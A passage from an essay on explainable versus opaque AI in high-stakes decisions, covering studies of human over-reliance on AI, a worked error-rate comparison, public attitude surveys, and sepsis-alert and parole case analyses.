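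Da Silva also believes that opaque systems can meet a widely used standard for rationing care, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons that people could accept, and a chance to appeal. The appeal is the hardest requirement to meet. A patient refused treatment could challenge the hospital's decision to use the system, but if nobody knows why it ranked her low, she will struggle to show that it was wrong about her. Da Silva mainly defends lower-risk tools and admits that some medical software escapes proper review. He would fix this by improving the review of all medical products.

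Researchers disagree about whether medical decision-support systems must be explainable. Freyer and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on the question. Seventeen supported a general requirement and 27 opposed it, ten of them on the grounds that the need might depend on the context. Some writers agree that post-hoc explanations are flawed but draw opposite conclusions. One group would let hospitals use well-tested opaque systems, while others, in three papers, would allow only interpretable models. The count doesn't show who is right, and it covers only health care, where better predictions can save lives, so one can't assume that the same majority would defend opaque systems in courts or welfare offices.

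### Accurate systems that lead to worse decisions

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and points out that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision. In one study he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. An AI system was right 86% of the time, but one group of participants was right 55.5% of the time without its help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

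People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. In a third study, 758 business consultants worked on two kinds of task, some with GPT-4. It improved their performance by 40% at developing new products, but those who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't at solving business problems, where it lacked some of the context. Brief training in how to use GPT-4 made the harm greater.

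These studies show that opaque systems can make decisions worse, but not that explanations would improve them. As an earlier section described, explanations have made little difference on average. Buijsman acknowledges this and suggests that current methods don't give people real understanding. He also cites a few encouraging results. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who saw only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate, and explanations seemed to reduce the risk of this.

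If only outcomes matter, the hotel study could even support removing the human, since the AI alone would have been right 86% of the time. To answer this, Buijsman must rely on his other arguments, about people's ability to shape their own lives and to challenge decisions. He concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

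He proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. At one insurance company, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get reasons from the person who refused it. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans separately, and patients had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This detected more cancers with less work than using two radiologists.

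These designs work well when one of the possible answers does little harm. If an insurer pays a bad claim, it loses some money, and nobody needs to contest the decision. The designs are harder to use when either answer can seriously hurt someone.

### Counting the errors that remain

If Buijsman is right that people's corrections matter as much as the system's own accuracy, a fair comparison has to include both. Counting errors alone, an explainable system is better when

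its error rate × the share of its errors that people leave uncorrected

is lower than the same product for the opaque system. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- explainable system: 5.5% × 0.7 = 3.85%
- opaque system: 5% × 0.9 = 4.5%

In 10,000 decisions, the explainable system makes 550 errors and the opaque system makes 500. People correct 30% of the explainable system's errors but only 10% of the opaque system's, which leaves 385 and 450. The explainable system would still do better if people corrected only about 19% of its errors. If it made 700 errors, people would have to correct more than 35% of them for it to beat the opaque system.

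This test assumes that people never overturn a correct output. To include that mistake, let *e* be the system's error rate, *u* the share of errors left uncorrected and *v* the share of correct outputs that people wrongly overturn:

Final error rate = *e* × *u* + (1 − *e*) × *v*

Suppose that explanations lead people to overturn 2% of correct outputs, instead of 1% without them. The result is then reversed:

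- explainable system: 3.85% + 94.5% × 0.02 = 5.74%
- opaque system: 4.5% + 95% × 0.01 = 5.45%

The simple test would count against the explanations in the used-car experiment, even though they improved decisions overall by leading people to follow more of the correct advice.

Even the fuller test leaves out a good deal:

- Respect: a refused applicant may deserve reasons even if they don't make the system more accurate.
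- Gaming: people may exploit a system once they understand it, which would raise its error rate.
- Blame: the test doesn't consider who will answer for the errors that remain.
- Severity: a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy each count as one error.
- Distribution: a lower total could hide more errors for one group.

A decision-maker could account for severity by weighting worse errors more heavily, and could run the test separately for each group. The numbers have to come from people doing the real job with the real system, because a technical test of the software can't measure *u* or *v*.

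### What the public prefers

The public values explanations, but often less than accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable across many uses, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose, they prioritized accuracy under those same conditions.

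Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two 18-member citizens' juries in the UK. Each spent five days comparing three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors favoured accuracy. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. They said explanations could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias.

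The jurors' view on kidney allocation conflicts with the claim that fair allocation requires explainability. Thirty-six people can't settle that question, though they had more time to think about it than most survey respondents do. Both studies also asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability, but that choice is unnecessary when an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.

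### A sepsis alert and a parole decision

The criteria lead to different conclusions about two opaque systems whose mistakes can be very serious. One is hospital software that warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other is software that labels a prisoner as high risk, and a parole board uses the label to help decide whether to release him.

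| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Parole label |
|---|---|---|
| Tested reliability | Acceptable after trials on similar patients | Hard to test, because refused prisoners stay in prison |
| Kind of decision | Acceptable if an alert only leads to tests | Unacceptable, because the decision needs reasons |
| Checkable output | Partly checkable | Not checkable when the board decides |
| Justifiable results | Acceptable if its benefits and errors are fairly shared | Acceptable only if the board can justify its decisions |
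| Distance from the final decision | Better if it suggests tests than if it gives a diagnosis | Unacceptable if the label largely settles the decision |

London and Buijsman disagree less about sepsis alerts than they seem to. An alert that predicts sepsis well might still fail because staff ignore it or stop watching for symptoms themselves. But London also wants trials that measure what happens to patients, and a trial in which staff use the alert would reveal these problems.

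Tests may not make an explanation unnecessary, because doctors often have to start antibiotics before the results arrive, and no single test settles whether someone has sepsis. For a while, a doctor may have to act on an alert that she can't verify. If the alert also showed that the patient's blood pressure was falling, she could at least check that at the bedside. Buijsman describes a system that avoids some of this difficulty by suggesting possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce uncertainty, without diagnosing sepsis itself. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis, although she still has to decide what to do while she waits for them.

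The answer would change if the hospital used the same sepsis score to decide which of two patients got its last intensive care bed. The hospital would then be allocating a scarce resource, and the patient who didn't get the bed would have a claim to an explanation, whereas she had no such claim when the score only prompted a blood test.

In the parole case, the main disagreement is over whether the board may use the label at all. In a 2019 paper, Robbins imagines a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is high risk. The judge can accept the label if the officer's reason is that she threatened more violence while in custody, but should reject it if his reason is that she is dark-skinned and looks menacing. A judge also needs to know the reasons for a label that comes from software. An opaque model can't reliably provide them, so Robbins would allow only rules that people have written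 themselves. The reply about the law school suggests a less strict alternative, in which the board agrees on what should count and an interpretable model learns the weights. As an earlier section explained, such a model often loses little accuracy on recorded facts like these.

The criterion of justifiable results might permit an opaque label if the board could give good reasons of its own. The danger is that the label would sway the board's members, who would find respectable reasons afterwards. Buijsman's proposal guards against this by separating the system from the decision. For example, the software could schedule earlier hearings for prisoners who seem low risk, and the board could decide without seeing the scores. But the other prisoners would wait longer, and they could reasonably ask why.

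A parole board can't choose between an explainable system and an opaque one just by comparing error rates, because the board, like a lender, never finds out how the people it refused would have behaved. Even if the board knew the error rates exactly, a prisoner it refused would still need to know what to do before his next hearing.
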